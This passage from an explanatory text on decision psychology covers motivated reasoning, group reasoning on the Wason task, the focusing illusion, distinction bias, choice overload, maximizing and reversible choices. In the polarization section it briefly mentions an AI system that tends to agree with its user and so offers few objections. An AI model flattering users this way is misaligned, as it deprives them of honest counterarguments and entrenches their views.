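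But Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and they registered their main plan only after analysing data from 429 participants. Their participants were also right only half the time, no better than guessing. In the skin cream problem, people who saw data that agreed with their beliefs were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for those who saw data that contradicted their beliefs. This is surprising if people favour what they already think.

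Stagnaro and colleagues also found that people were 6 points more accurate when the correct answer matched their prior beliefs. Taking those beliefs into account reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 points to 8.1, so prior beliefs seem to explain some of the bias, but not most of it. Their real share could be larger, because a short survey question measures beliefs imperfectly. Stagnaro and colleagues found no sign that numerate people relied more on their prior beliefs, which is a good reason to doubt Yu and Opfer's unplanned result.

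Some surveys also support the idea that good reasoners are more biased. *Pro‐Science Beliefs* describes studies in which liberals and conservatives who scored high on reflective thinking disagreed most about climate change. But reflective people may also read more, and a conservative who has read a lot of conservative commentary will have firmer beliefs for that reason alone. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little motivated reasoning across a wide range of disputed scientific topics. People who reasoned better generally had more pro-science beliefs. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* suggests that skilled reasoning may contribute to one-sided thinking only on topics that are both complex and divisive, such as climate change.

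Most people who misread the table probably thought about it too little. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, ran two experiments with a similar table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for Islamic extremism. People were again more accurate when the right answer suited their ideology. Instructions on how to calculate the proportions reduced this bias only slightly, but putting the calculated percentages in the table reduced it substantially. Many people seem willing to accept an unwelcome result if they don't have to do several steps of arithmetic to find it.

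### Four cards and a group of five

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that most people get wrong. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards one must turn over to test this rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

Most people pick just the A, or the A and the 4. They are right about the A, because an odd number on its back would break the rule. But the 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its back, since the rule doesn't say that only vowels go with even numbers. The other card to turn over is the 7, because a vowel on its back would break the rule. Only about 10 percent of people working alone give the right answer.

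Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the puzzle to 143 college students, some alone and some in groups of five or six. Of those working alone, 9 percent solved it, compared with 75 percent of the groups. Among groups whose members had each tried it alone first, 80 percent solved it.

A group could do better just because it is more likely to contain someone who knows the answer. If each person has a 9 percent chance of solving the puzzle, the chance that at least one of five people solves it is

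1 − 0.91⁵ = 0.38

A group of six has a 0.43 chance of including someone who starts with the right answer. So if those people always convinced the others, only about 40 percent of the groups should have succeeded. The rest of the improvement must have come from groups in which nobody began with the right answer. Mercier and Sperber say this often happens in such tasks because several people are each partly right, and discussion helps the group keep the correct parts. The size of this benefit is uncertain because only about 30 students worked entirely alone. If the true success rate for individuals were 20 percent, 67 to 74 percent of the groups would contain someone who could solve the puzzle.

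Mercier and Sperber also argue against two simpler explanations, that people defer to whoever seems cleverest and that they try harder in groups. Recordings of the discussions show that most people changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong. Deferring to the cleverest person also wouldn't work very well, because intelligence has a correlation of only 0.33 with success on the puzzle. As for effort, research on many other tasks shows that groups usually achieve less than one would expect from their members' abilities, and paying people to solve the puzzle doesn't help much.

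A confident person might still sway the group whether or not she is right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested this in *Arguments, more than confidence, explain the good performance of reasoning groups* (2014). In one of their puzzles, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes in either case. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

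In two of the experiments, participants worked alone and then read an argument against their answer, with no indication of how confident its author was. Many people with a wrong answer switched to the right one, and hardly anyone switched from right to wrong. The most confident participants were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. In two further experiments, one with adults and one with ten-year-olds, people discussed the puzzles in groups. A member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when she wasn't the most confident. Many participants could then solve a new puzzle of the same kind alone, so they had understood the argument and hadn't just gone along with it.

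### Groups that agree, and questions without a provable answer

These benefits depend on disagreement. When everyone in a group already leans the same way, discussion usually makes them lean further. Suppose five colleagues each favour moving to a new office. Each knows three reasons to move that the others don't, and all five know the same single reason to stay, which is the cost. After they share their reasons in a meeting, each knows 15 reasons to move and still only one to stay.

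The colleagues have some reason to become more confident, since nobody has lied or put pressure on anyone and every argument may be sound. But each of them had looked mainly for reasons to move, so the 15-to-one ratio exaggerates the case for moving. A colleague who wanted to stay would have brought three reasons of her own and found fault with some of theirs. When group members disagree at the start, discussion often makes their views less extreme.

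Mercier and Sperber say that polarization is specific to artificial situations, such as juries and committees, where people have to debate something they already agree about, but it seems likely to happen in ordinary life too. People tend to choose friends who share their views, and friends often discuss politics at length without disagreeing. Someone who tests her ideas only on people like her, or on an AI system that tends to agree with its user, will hear more arguments in favor of her ideas but few objections.

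Discussion also works on puzzles because once someone explains why the 7 matters, the others can see for themselves that she is right. Two people who disagree about whether a room feels gloomy have no such proof to settle it. Mercier and Sperber note that results are very mixed across the many other tasks researchers have given to groups.

The success of groups on the card puzzle is therefore weak evidence that talking to a friend would help Nadia choose between her two flats. If the friend asks her to justify her preference, she might talk herself into the flat that is easier to defend. But many preferences rest partly on beliefs that someone else can check. The friend may know that the train to flat A is usually late, or remember that Nadia complained about her last commute almost every day.

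## Comparing options side by side and predicting what will satisfy

A friend can tell Nadia that the train to flat A is usually late, but Nadia still has to predict how much she will mind. She will probably do this by comparing the two flats side by side, which is called joint evaluation. Once she moves in, she will mostly judge her flat on its own, which is called separate evaluation, because the other flat is no longer in front of her. She may then rarely think about a difference that seemed large during the viewings. If so, comparing options can change how much weight people give each attribute, even when nobody asks them for reasons.

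### Life satisfaction in California and the Midwest

In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in southern California and two in the Midwest. They randomly assigned students to rate either their own lives or the life of someone with similar values and interests at another of the four universities. Ratings ran from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied). The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest.

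| | Students' own ratings | Midwesterners' predictions | Californians' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Climate overall | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |

Students in both regions were right that Californians liked their climate more, but wrong to think this would make Californians more satisfied with life as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman call this error the focusing illusion. When people judge a whole while paying attention to one part of it, they give that part too much weight.

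In the Midwesterners' predictions, each extra point of satisfaction with the climate corresponded to 0.18 extra points of satisfaction with life (0.57 / 3.12). In the students' own ratings, the figure was 0.004 (0.01 / 2.35). The comparison is crude because the regions differ in more than climate, but it gives an idea of how much the weight placed on climate may differ between the predictions and the ratings.

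The evidence that attention caused the mistake is weaker. Students who rated someone in the other region gave climate only slightly more importance than those who rated someone in their own region (3.28 versus 3.06 out of 5). The predicted gap in life satisfaction was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for predicted satisfaction with winter weather, but the same happened when they controlled for predicted satisfaction with cultural opportunities. A vague belief that life is better in California could have raised students' expectations of both its culture and its outdoor life.

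The students had also chosen their universities, and the researchers didn't follow anyone who moved. Someone who hates the cold might gain a lot by leaving Michigan, even if the average student wouldn't.

Overall life satisfaction also may not be the right standard. Schkade and Kahneman accept that the better climate probably brings real pleasure, and suggest that people don't think about the weather when they sum up their lives. A student in Los Angeles may therefore enjoy hundreds of mild afternoons that aren't reflected in her overall rating. Such ratings also depend on what people are paying attention to. In an earlier study by other researchers, the correlation between students' happiness and how many dates they had been on in the past month was only 0.12 when they were asked about happiness first, but 0.66 when they were asked about dates first.

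Knowing someone who lives with a condition seems to make predictions about it less gloomy. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known a paraplegic person estimated 43 percent bad moods and 32 percent good ones. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20 percent bad and 53 percent good. The students weren't randomly assigned to these groups, but the result suggests that asking someone who lives in a place may work better than imagining life there.

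### Student houses and first homes

Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) had a better test because they studied students whom a university had randomly assigned to houses. The students overestimated how much their house would affect their happiness. When predicting, they gave far more weight to physical features, which varied a lot between houses, than to social life, which varied less. Yet when the researchers asked them directly what determines happiness, the students correctly said that social life mattered more.

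This mistake needn't lead anyone to choose the wrong house. In the weighted-sum model, the difference between two options is

V(A) − V(B) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂)

where a and b are the scores of the two options on each attribute. If the houses are equally sociable, social life drops out of the comparison, as it should. Suppose Leo scores house A at 8 for its rooms and house B at 4, and gives both 7 for company. When he imagines living there, he gives rooms a weight of 0.8 and company 0.2. When he actually lives there, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8:

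Imagined: A = 7.8, B = 4.6, a difference of 3.2

Lived: A = 7.2, B = 6.4, a difference of 0.8

Leo is right to prefer A in both cases. But suppose A also means a long bus ride that takes 2 points off his satisfaction. He would still choose A, because he would expect 5.8 from it and 4.6 from the other option. He would end up with 5.2, when the other option would have given him 6.4. Exaggerating the difference between two options does harm when people give up something else to get the one they prefer.

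Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, compared Germans' forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with how satisfied they turned out to be. People who moved into a home they had bought did become more satisfied, but by less in the long run than they had expected. The later, published abstract, which Neuroscience News reproduces, limits this finding to buyers for whom the purchase was a main reason for moving. Those buyers are the most likely to have been thinking about the purchase when they made their forecasts, which fits the focusing illusion. But this wasn't an experiment, and other events during the five years could also have left buyers less satisfied than they expected.

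### Numbers that mean little on their own

The students in these studies gave too much weight to a difference they could easily picture. Comparison can also add weight to an attribute that people would otherwise find hard to judge. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary tended to offer more.

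Hsee's explanation is that the two attributes differ in evaluability, or how easily people can tell whether a value is good without comparing it with another. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so they mostly ignore the number until they see a dictionary with twice as many.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average offers from a similar experiment about hiring a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9.

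| | 70 programs, grades 3.0 | 10 programs, grades 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The overall reversal was highly significant in each experiment, but one of the two gaps behind it was not. The gap between the dictionaries was not significant when students saw only one, and the gap between the programmers was not significant when students saw both (p was about 0.1 in each case).

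A third experiment tested the explanation more directly by changing how much people knew. Each of 202 students was offered a CD player with better sound that held 5 discs, one with worse sound that held 20, or both. They learned the sound quality only as a distortion rating, 0.003 percent for the first player and 0.01 percent for the second. Some students also learned that most players have ratings between 0.002 and 0.012 percent.

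| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, saw both | $228 | $204 |
| No range given, saw one | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, saw both | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, saw one | $222 | $177 |

Knowing the range removed the reversal. This is good evidence for Hsee's explanation, and it suggests that such reversals could be prevented simply by giving people the range whenever they have to judge an unfamiliar number. But a buyer who knows the range can tell only how a player compares with others on the market, not whether she would hear the difference at home.

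### Distinction bias

In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people who compare options often exaggerate how much a difference will affect their happiness. In their view, someone who experiences only one option can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not exactly how good. She will notice whether her job is interesting or tedious, because that difference crosses the reference point between good and bad. She is much less likely to notice whether her house has 3,000 or 4,000 square feet, which is only a matter of degree, although the difference looks large when she compares the two sizes.

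In their first experiment, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems on campus. One group considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each. Each of the other students considered only one figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness (1 to 9), four figures compared | Happiness, one figure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
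| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures expected 240 sales to make them far happier than 80 would, but those who saw only one figure were about equally happy with any number above zero. Comparison also made students underestimate the difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies. Because students know what a B means, comparing made no difference when a professor's grade for the book replaced the sales figures.

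All this was hypothetical, so a second experiment used a real experience. Students who compared the tasks expected to feel better after reading 25 positive words, such as "love", than after reading 10 (6.73 against 6.03). Students who actually read one of the lists felt no better after the longer one (6.27 against 6.69). Likewise, students who compared lists of negative words expected the longer one to make them feel worse, but those who read it felt no worse than those who read the shorter one.

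In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments and reproduced the book-sales result. However, the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications records the overall outcome as mixed, so distinction bias has firmer support for imagined events than for real ones.

One of Hsee and Zhang's experiments tested whether this bias leads to bad choices. Students in China could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Sixty-five percent chose the failure and the bigger chocolate. Other students were given one of these combinations and not told about the other. On a happiness scale from −4 to +4, those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71, and those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41. The bigger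 chocolate didn't make people any happier than the smaller one.

Hsee and Zhang conclude that students chose badly because they expected too much from the bigger chocolate. But the students' own predictions don't fully support this. They predicted a happiness of 2.17 from writing about a success and −0.96 from a failure, and 1.02 from the small chocolate and 2.31 from the large one. Adding these up gives

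Success and small chocolate: 2.17 + 1.02 = 3.19

Failure and large chocolate: −0.96 + 2.31 = 1.35

On these figures, the students should have chosen the success, although pleasures may not simply add up and averages can hide differences between people. Hsee and Zhang also asked another 33 students which combination would make other people happier. Two thirds picked the failure, but with so few students that could easily be chance.

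Some of the students may have chosen the bigger chocolate because taking more seemed sensible. In a related experiment that Hsee and Zhang describe, most participants said they would choose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, even though most said they would enjoy the small one more. If people do choose what they can justify most easily, they could choose poorly even when they correctly predict what they will enjoy.

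### Reasons for choosing and reasons for rejecting

The psychologist Eldar Shafir proposed in 1993 that people look for merits when they choose an option and for faults when they reject one. An option with striking merits and striking faults should then be chosen often and also rejected often. In one of his problems, participants decided a custody case between an unremarkable parent and one with strong points both for and against. When asked which parent should be awarded custody, 64 percent picked the second parent, but when others were asked which should be denied it, 55 percent picked the same parent. The two figures add up to 119 percent, whereas they would add up to about 100 if the wording made no difference.

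*Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems in a preregistered online study of 1,026 people. The table shows the results for three of the problems.

| Option with more merits and faults | Original: chosen + rejected | Replication: chosen + rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Parent seeking custody | 64% + 55% = 119% | 54% + 48% = 102% |
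| One of two lotteries | 77% + 40% = 117% | 85% + 33% = 119% |
| Election candidate | 21% + 92% = 113% | 9% + 71% = 80% |

Two lottery problems showed the effect Shafir had predicted, two problems showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, and four showed no clear effect. The average effect across all eight problems was −0.01 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), compared with 0.32 in the original study.

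An earlier project, Many Labs 2, had also failed to replicate the custody problem. Shafir objected that it had tested only one of his eight problems, that it hadn't varied the order of the options, and that the meaning of the descriptions might have changed since the 1990s. The first two objections don't apply to the new study. But it gave everyone all eight problems in a row, whereas Shafir's students had seen two or three, with other tasks in between.

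The wording of the question still mattered in some problems. Chandrashekar and colleagues think Wedell's 1997 explanation fits the pattern better. According to Wedell, people feel more need to justify choosing than rejecting, so they give more weight to the differences between the options when they choose, which widens the popular option's lead. In the election problem, 91 percent chose the unremarkable candidate when asked whom to vote for, but only 71 percent favoured him when asked whom to vote against.

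Participants' mistakes could also explain these figures. If about a quarter of the people asked to reject an option instead picked the one they wanted, support for the favourite would fall from 91 to about 70 percent in the election problem, and from 85 to about 68 percent in the lottery problem. The actual figures were 71 and 67 percent. Excluding participants who failed attention checks didn't change the results, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Either way, the general rule that people look for merits when choosing and faults when rejecting now has little support.

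### When comparison is the better guide

Judging options separately can lead people to prefer one that is plainly inferior. In a 1998 study by Hsee, one ice cream seller put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup. People who saw only one serving offered to pay more for the overflowing 7 ounces, while people who saw both offered more for the 8 ounces.

Hsee found the same "less is better" effect with dinnerware. People offered more for a set of 24 intact pieces than for a set containing the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and nine broken ones, but only when they saw one set at a time. Comparing the sets corrected a mistake, since anyone who bought the larger set could throw away the broken pieces and still have more intact ones. Vonasch and colleagues published a close replication of Hsee's less-is-better research in 2023 and described it as mostly successful.

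Comparison can also make judgments fairer. Iris Bohnet and colleagues have argued that employers who assess one candidate at a time are more likely to fall back on stereotypes about men and women, while those who compare candidates pay more attention to past performance. This fits Hsee's explanation. A single test score may be hard to interpret, so employers may rely on a stereotype instead, but two scores are easy to compare. In the programmer experiment, the students who saw both candidates likewise had a better basis for their offers, if experience with the language is what the job requires.

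In other cases it is hard to say which judgment is mistaken. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment about settling a dispute with a neighbour. When participants compared two settlements directly, 75 percent found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When participants rated the settlements one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal split higher. Comparing the settlements makes it clear that the equal split costs the participant $100. But someone who takes the $600 will still live next door to the person who got $800, and may think about that more often than about the extra $100.

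Hsee and Zhang suggest evaluating options the way one will later experience them. Someone buying a dress for a party where guests will compare outfits should compare dresses in the shop, but someone buying loudspeakers should judge each pair on its own, because she will hear only one pair at home. They make an exception when the aim is something other than enjoyment. For example, comparing applicants works better for admitting the students with the most academic potential.

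That exception applies to many choices. A slightly safer car feels no different to drive, but it may save the driver's life. An extra $10,000 a year may not make someone noticeably happier on an ordinary day, but it could pay for her retirement or for a year without work. Separate evaluation is a good guide to what people will notice, but they also have reason to care about benefits like these.

For the loudspeakers, Hsee and Zhang recommend listening to one pair, writing down an overall impression, having a cup of tea and then listening to the other pair in a different room. This is an untested guess, and it goes against the usual advice to compare options carefully. Nadia could compare the rents and train times side by side, since those are hard to judge alone, and then visit each flat on a different day and imagine an ordinary Tuesday there.

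## Many options, long searches and regret

Nadia had two flats to choose from, but a property website might offer her two hundred. In standard economic theory the extra flats can't make her worse off, because she is free to ignore them, but many psychologists doubt this. They use the term "choice overload" for cases where having many options makes people choose worse, feel less satisfied or fail to choose. The best-known evidence comes from another jam study.

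### Six jams or twenty-four

In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting stall at the entrance of an upscale Californian grocery store. The stall displayed either six or 24 exotic jams, and everyone who stopped received a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, 60 percent of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display and 40 percent at the smaller one. But only 3 percent of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one.

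The larger display may have attracted people who were merely curious, but that could explain only part of the fall in the share of people who bought jam after stopping, from 30 percent to 3. Out of every 100 shoppers who passed, 40 stopped when the stall displayed six jams and about 12 bought some. When it displayed 24, 60 stopped and about two bought some. If the extra 20 people had no interest in buying, 12 of the 60 should still have bought jam, which is 20 percent. The coupon was also valid for the whole range, so shoppers who had seen only six jams could still buy any of the others. The two displays therefore differed more in what shoppers saw than in what they could choose.

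Iyengar and Lepper also had 67 people choose from either six or 30 exotic chocolates. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) reports that those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they chose at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people who chose from six. When offered either money or a box of chocolates for taking part, 12 percent of those who had 30 options took the chocolates, compared with 48 percent of those who had six. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* also reports lower satisfaction among jam buyers who had seen the larger display, but Iyengar and Lepper measured satisfaction only with the chocolates.

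### An average close to zero

Benjamin Scheibehenne tried to reproduce these effects for his doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*. He found no overload in three replications with 850 participants. In the largest, 504 people in an upscale German supermarket saw either six or 24 jams. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 in the original jam study. His colleague Rainer Greifeneder repeated the chocolate study with 80 people and didn't find the effect either.

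Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations toward overload (95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), which is practically zero. Published experiments found more overload than unpublished ones, and older experiments found more than recent ones. Both patterns would be expected if journals had at first preferred the surprising result.

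The number of options can still matter in particular cases even if the average effect is zero. The pooled results varied more than chance would normally allow, and Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.35. If those effects are normally distributed, around 30 percent of the comparisons involve overload of at least 0.2, and around 26 percent involve an equally large benefit from extra options. These percentages may be too high because a few extreme experiments produced much of the variation.

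Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice overload*, pooled 99 results from 7,202 participants and found more support for overload. They concluded that it is more likely when the task is difficult (because time is short, for example), when the options are hard to compare, when people are unsure what they want, and when they have no firm intention of buying anything. Once they took such conditions into account, they found a significant overall effect.

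Several experiments in the earlier meta-analysis varied a condition of this kind. The table gives the effect of a larger assortment in standard deviations, with positive numbers indicating overload.

| Options | Effect under one condition | Effect under another |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | Clear preferences beforehand: −0.36 | No clear preferences: 0.72 |
| Pencils | Described by one feature: −0.12 | Described by six features: 0.81 |
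| Jelly beans | Decided to buy, then selected: −0.67 | Selected, then decided whether to buy: 0.22 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure: 0.08 | Time pressure: 1.21 |

These figures show how both meta-analyses can be right. If half the people in the first chocolate experiment had clear preferences, the average would be 0.18. If two-thirds did, the average would be zero, even though the results within each group were the same. The average therefore depends on which situations researchers happened to study, and those were not a random sample of ordinary shopping.

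The evidence for these conditions is weaker than it looks in the table. The groups were small, with only 21 people choosing under time pressure. Scheibehenne and colleagues confirmed that people with expertise or clear preferences benefit from more options, but they found no set of conditions that reliably produces overload. In his thesis, Scheibehenne tested a series of proposed conditions on another 595 people and ruled out most of those conditions.

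Whether people knew they would have to justify their choice did matter. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that the best options in a large assortment tend to be similar, so it is harder to explain picking one over the others. Someone who can't explain a choice may prefer to pick nothing. On this account, overload comes partly from the need to give reasons, and a shopper who feels no need to justify her choice of jam may cope well with 24 options.

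### Newer tests of overload

Researchers usually look for overload by checking whether fewer people buy from the larger assortment. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that this test misses many cases, because a larger assortment should increase sales. About 12 percent of all passing shoppers bought jam when they saw six. Suppose shoppers' tastes for different jams are unrelated, so that 24 jams amount to four separate chances of finding something they want. The share who buy should then be

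1 − (1 − 0.12)⁴ = 0.40

If only 20 percent bought from the 24 jams, by the usual test the larger assortment would appear to have helped, even though 40 percent were expected to buy. The 40 percent figure is too high for a real shop, because someone who dislikes one jam will often dislike the others too, and Dean and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong. But the general point holds, so some of the null results in the meta-analyses may conceal overload.

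In their own experiment, participants chose among options whose values were written as sums in words, so working out each value took effort. A default option was always available. The full set contained 12 other options, and 78 small sets each contained one or two of those 12. On average, people chose the default more often in the small sets than in the full set, so the usual test would have detected no overload. But they chose it more often in the full set than in some of the small sets. That shouldn't happen if people pick what they like best, because every option in a small set was also in the full set. Dean and colleagues chose a task they expected to overwhelm people, so the result shows that researchers can overlook overload, but it can't be used to estimate how common overload is.

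In the experiment reported in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), the number of options accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in how confused people felt, but only 13 percent of the variation in their satisfaction. In the paper's model, satisfaction peaks at an intermediate number of options, which is plausible because few people want no choice at all. But Scheibehenne and colleagues had looked for such a curve across their 63 comparisons and found almost no sign of it.

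Too few options can also be a problem. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* compared people who were offered one, four or 16 mental health exercises. Those offered four or 16 were more satisfied with their decision than those offered one, and seemed more likely to do an exercise. There appears to be no large preregistered replication of the original chocolate experiment, so the evidence for its drop in satisfaction still comes from 67 people.

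### Job seekers who wanted the best

Some people may suffer more from a long list of options because they feel they have to examine all of them. Maximizing means searching for the best option instead of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for stopping at one that is good enough. Schwartz and his colleagues (2002) introduced the Maximization Scale, a questionnaire of 13 statements, to measure how strongly a person tends to maximize.

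Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better But Feeling Worse*, gave the scale to university students in the autumn of their final year and followed them as they looked for jobs. High scorers found jobs with starting salaries 20 percent higher than those of low scorers, but were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse throughout the search. According to the British Psychological Society, high scorers were also more likely to fantasize about jobs they hadn't applied for and to wish they had pursued even more jobs.

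The result shows that two measures of a good choice, pay and satisfaction, can conflict. A graduate with debts might sensibly accept some discontent for 20 percent more pay, particularly if later raises build on her first salary. In *The Tyranny of Choice*, published in Scientific American, Schwartz emphasizes the discontent. He reports that the most extreme maximizers get little pleasure from learning that they did better than other people, feel much worse when they learn that they did worse, and are more prone to regret after buying something.

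The study can't show that the long search made the students unhappy, because nobody randomly assigned them to search for the best job or to stop at a good one. People who maximize may differ in other ways. A student who worries a lot might apply to more employers and then also worry about the job she gets. *Taking Decisions Too Seriously* proposes that maximizers see decisions as more important than other people do. If so, every flaw in a job might bother them more, however long they had searched. The better-paid jobs may also have had longer hours or duller work. In that case, the students' mistake was giving salary too much weight, which is easy to do when comparing offers side by side.

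Iyengar and colleagues found that maximizers relied more on outside information and dwelt more on other options, and that these habits statistically accounted for their lower satisfaction. This is consistent with searching having made them less satisfied. But the students' habits weren't randomly assigned, and a disappointing job could itself make someone think about the jobs they missed.

The questionnaire also mixes wanting the best option with having trouble deciding. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* defines maximization as the goal of making the best choice, which a person can have without finding choices painful. Some of the 13 statements are about high standards or checking for something better, but others are about trouble deciding, such as when buying a gift. Someone can therefore get a high score partly because decisions distress her, which would also help explain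 why her decisions leave her dissatisfied.

Suppose that searching has no effect on satisfaction at all. Half of a group of job seekers are worriers, who rate any job at 6 out of 10, and the rest rate any job at 7.5. Because of the statements about difficulty, 70 percent of the worriers count as maximizers, compared with 30 percent of the others. The average ratings are then

Maximizers: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 7.5 = 6.45

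Satisficers: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7.5 = 7.05

The maximizers are 0.6 points less satisfied, although nobody's search made any difference. Critics of the scale have written new scales that don't measure difficulty in deciding, and some of these critics found that maximizers, as identified by the new scales, were no less satisfied with life than other people. This weakens the claim that wanting the best makes people miserable, but an exhausting search might still do so.

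If a desire for the best makes long lists harmful, maximizers should be especially prone to choice overload. Scheibehenne and colleagues call this plausible, but the studies in their meta-analysis that formally tested it did not find this pattern. The researchers suspect that a better measure of maximizing, designed for one kind of decision at a time, might produce a different result.

### Photographs that could be exchanged

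The job seekers kept thinking about jobs they hadn't taken. Researchers can test whether this does harm by varying how easily people can change their minds, as Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert did in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002). Students learned to take and print photographs, made prints of their two favourites and then had to give one up. Gilbert and Ebert told some of them that they could swap the print they had kept for the other one during the next few days, and told the rest that the choice was final.

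Students who could exchange their print liked it less than students who couldn't, even after the deadline for exchanging it had passed. Other students didn't expect the chance to exchange their prints to affect how much they would like them. In another study, most participants wanted that chance.

Gilbert and Ebert argue that people who are stuck with something start to look for its merits and play down its faults, usually without noticing. They have less need to do this while they can still exchange it. A student who might still swap her print also has a reason to keep comparing it with the other one.

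A 2011 experiment by Lottie Bullens and colleagues supports part of this explanation. People who had made a reversible decision did worse on a test of working memory than people who had made a final one, possibly because the decision still occupied some of their attention. The experiment is related to the photography study but did not repeat it, and the photography study seems to have no large preregistered replication. Like the poster experiment, the photography study measured satisfaction days after a real choice and is open to the same doubts about small samples.

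Even if the effect is real, it doesn't follow that people should refuse the chance to change their minds. The students who couldn't exchange their prints had not chosen better pictures. They only liked them more, and sometimes a person really has chosen badly. Suppose being able to go back costs someone c points of satisfaction. With probability p she discovers a mistake, and correcting it gains her g points. The chance to go back is worth having if

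p × g > c

If being able to change her mind lowers her satisfaction by 1 point and correcting a mistake raises it by 3, the option is worth having only if the chance that she has made a mistake is more than one in three. The chance is unlikely to be that high with two photographs she has already studied closely. It is much more likely to be that high with a flat she has visited for ten minutes, so a break clause in the lease may well be worth some restlessness.

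Thinking about regret may also have a different effect before a choice than after it. In *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?*, people who imagined regret before deciding were more satisfied with their choices than people who didn't. In its third experiment, satisfaction ratings among people with plenty of time were 4.64 if they had anticipated regret and 3.83 if they hadn't. Under time pressure, the ratings were 4.60 and 4.50. The larger gap without time pressure could be due to chance, and the overall effect of anticipating regret was small and only just significant (p = 0.037). But like the decoy research, the experiment suggests that people can use regret while the choice is still open.

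### Coin tosses for people who couldn't decide

In a study published in 2021, the economist Steven Levitt looked at people who were struggling to make a choice. On a website connected with his *Freakonomics* books, they described their decision, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or dye their hair. The site then tossed a virtual coin. Heads meant making the change and tails meant leaving things as they were. The site tossed more than 20,000 coins, and Levitt surveyed the visitors two and six months later.

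People could ignore the coin, and many did. But for important decisions, those who got heads were more likely to make the change than those who got tails. They were also more satisfied with their decision and happier six months later.

People who reported making a change were happier than people who didn't, but that comparison alone proves little. Someone with a good offer elsewhere is more likely to quit, and she would probably have been happier anyway. The coin gets around this because it was random. If it affected happiness only by getting some people to change, then the average effect of changing, for the people it influenced, is

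(happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Suppose 50 percent of people change after heads and 40 percent after tails, and average happiness is 6.7 after heads and 6.5 after tails. The difference of 0.2 must come from the 10 percent whose decision the coin changed, so they gained an average of 2 points.

Dividing by such a small number also magnifies errors. Not everyone answered the later surveys, and people who had quit after flipping heads and regretted it may have been less willing to reply. If that raised the average after heads by just 0.1, the estimated benefit in this example would be twice its true size. Levitt also surveyed participants' friends and relatives to check the self-reports, but those who replied may not have been typical either.

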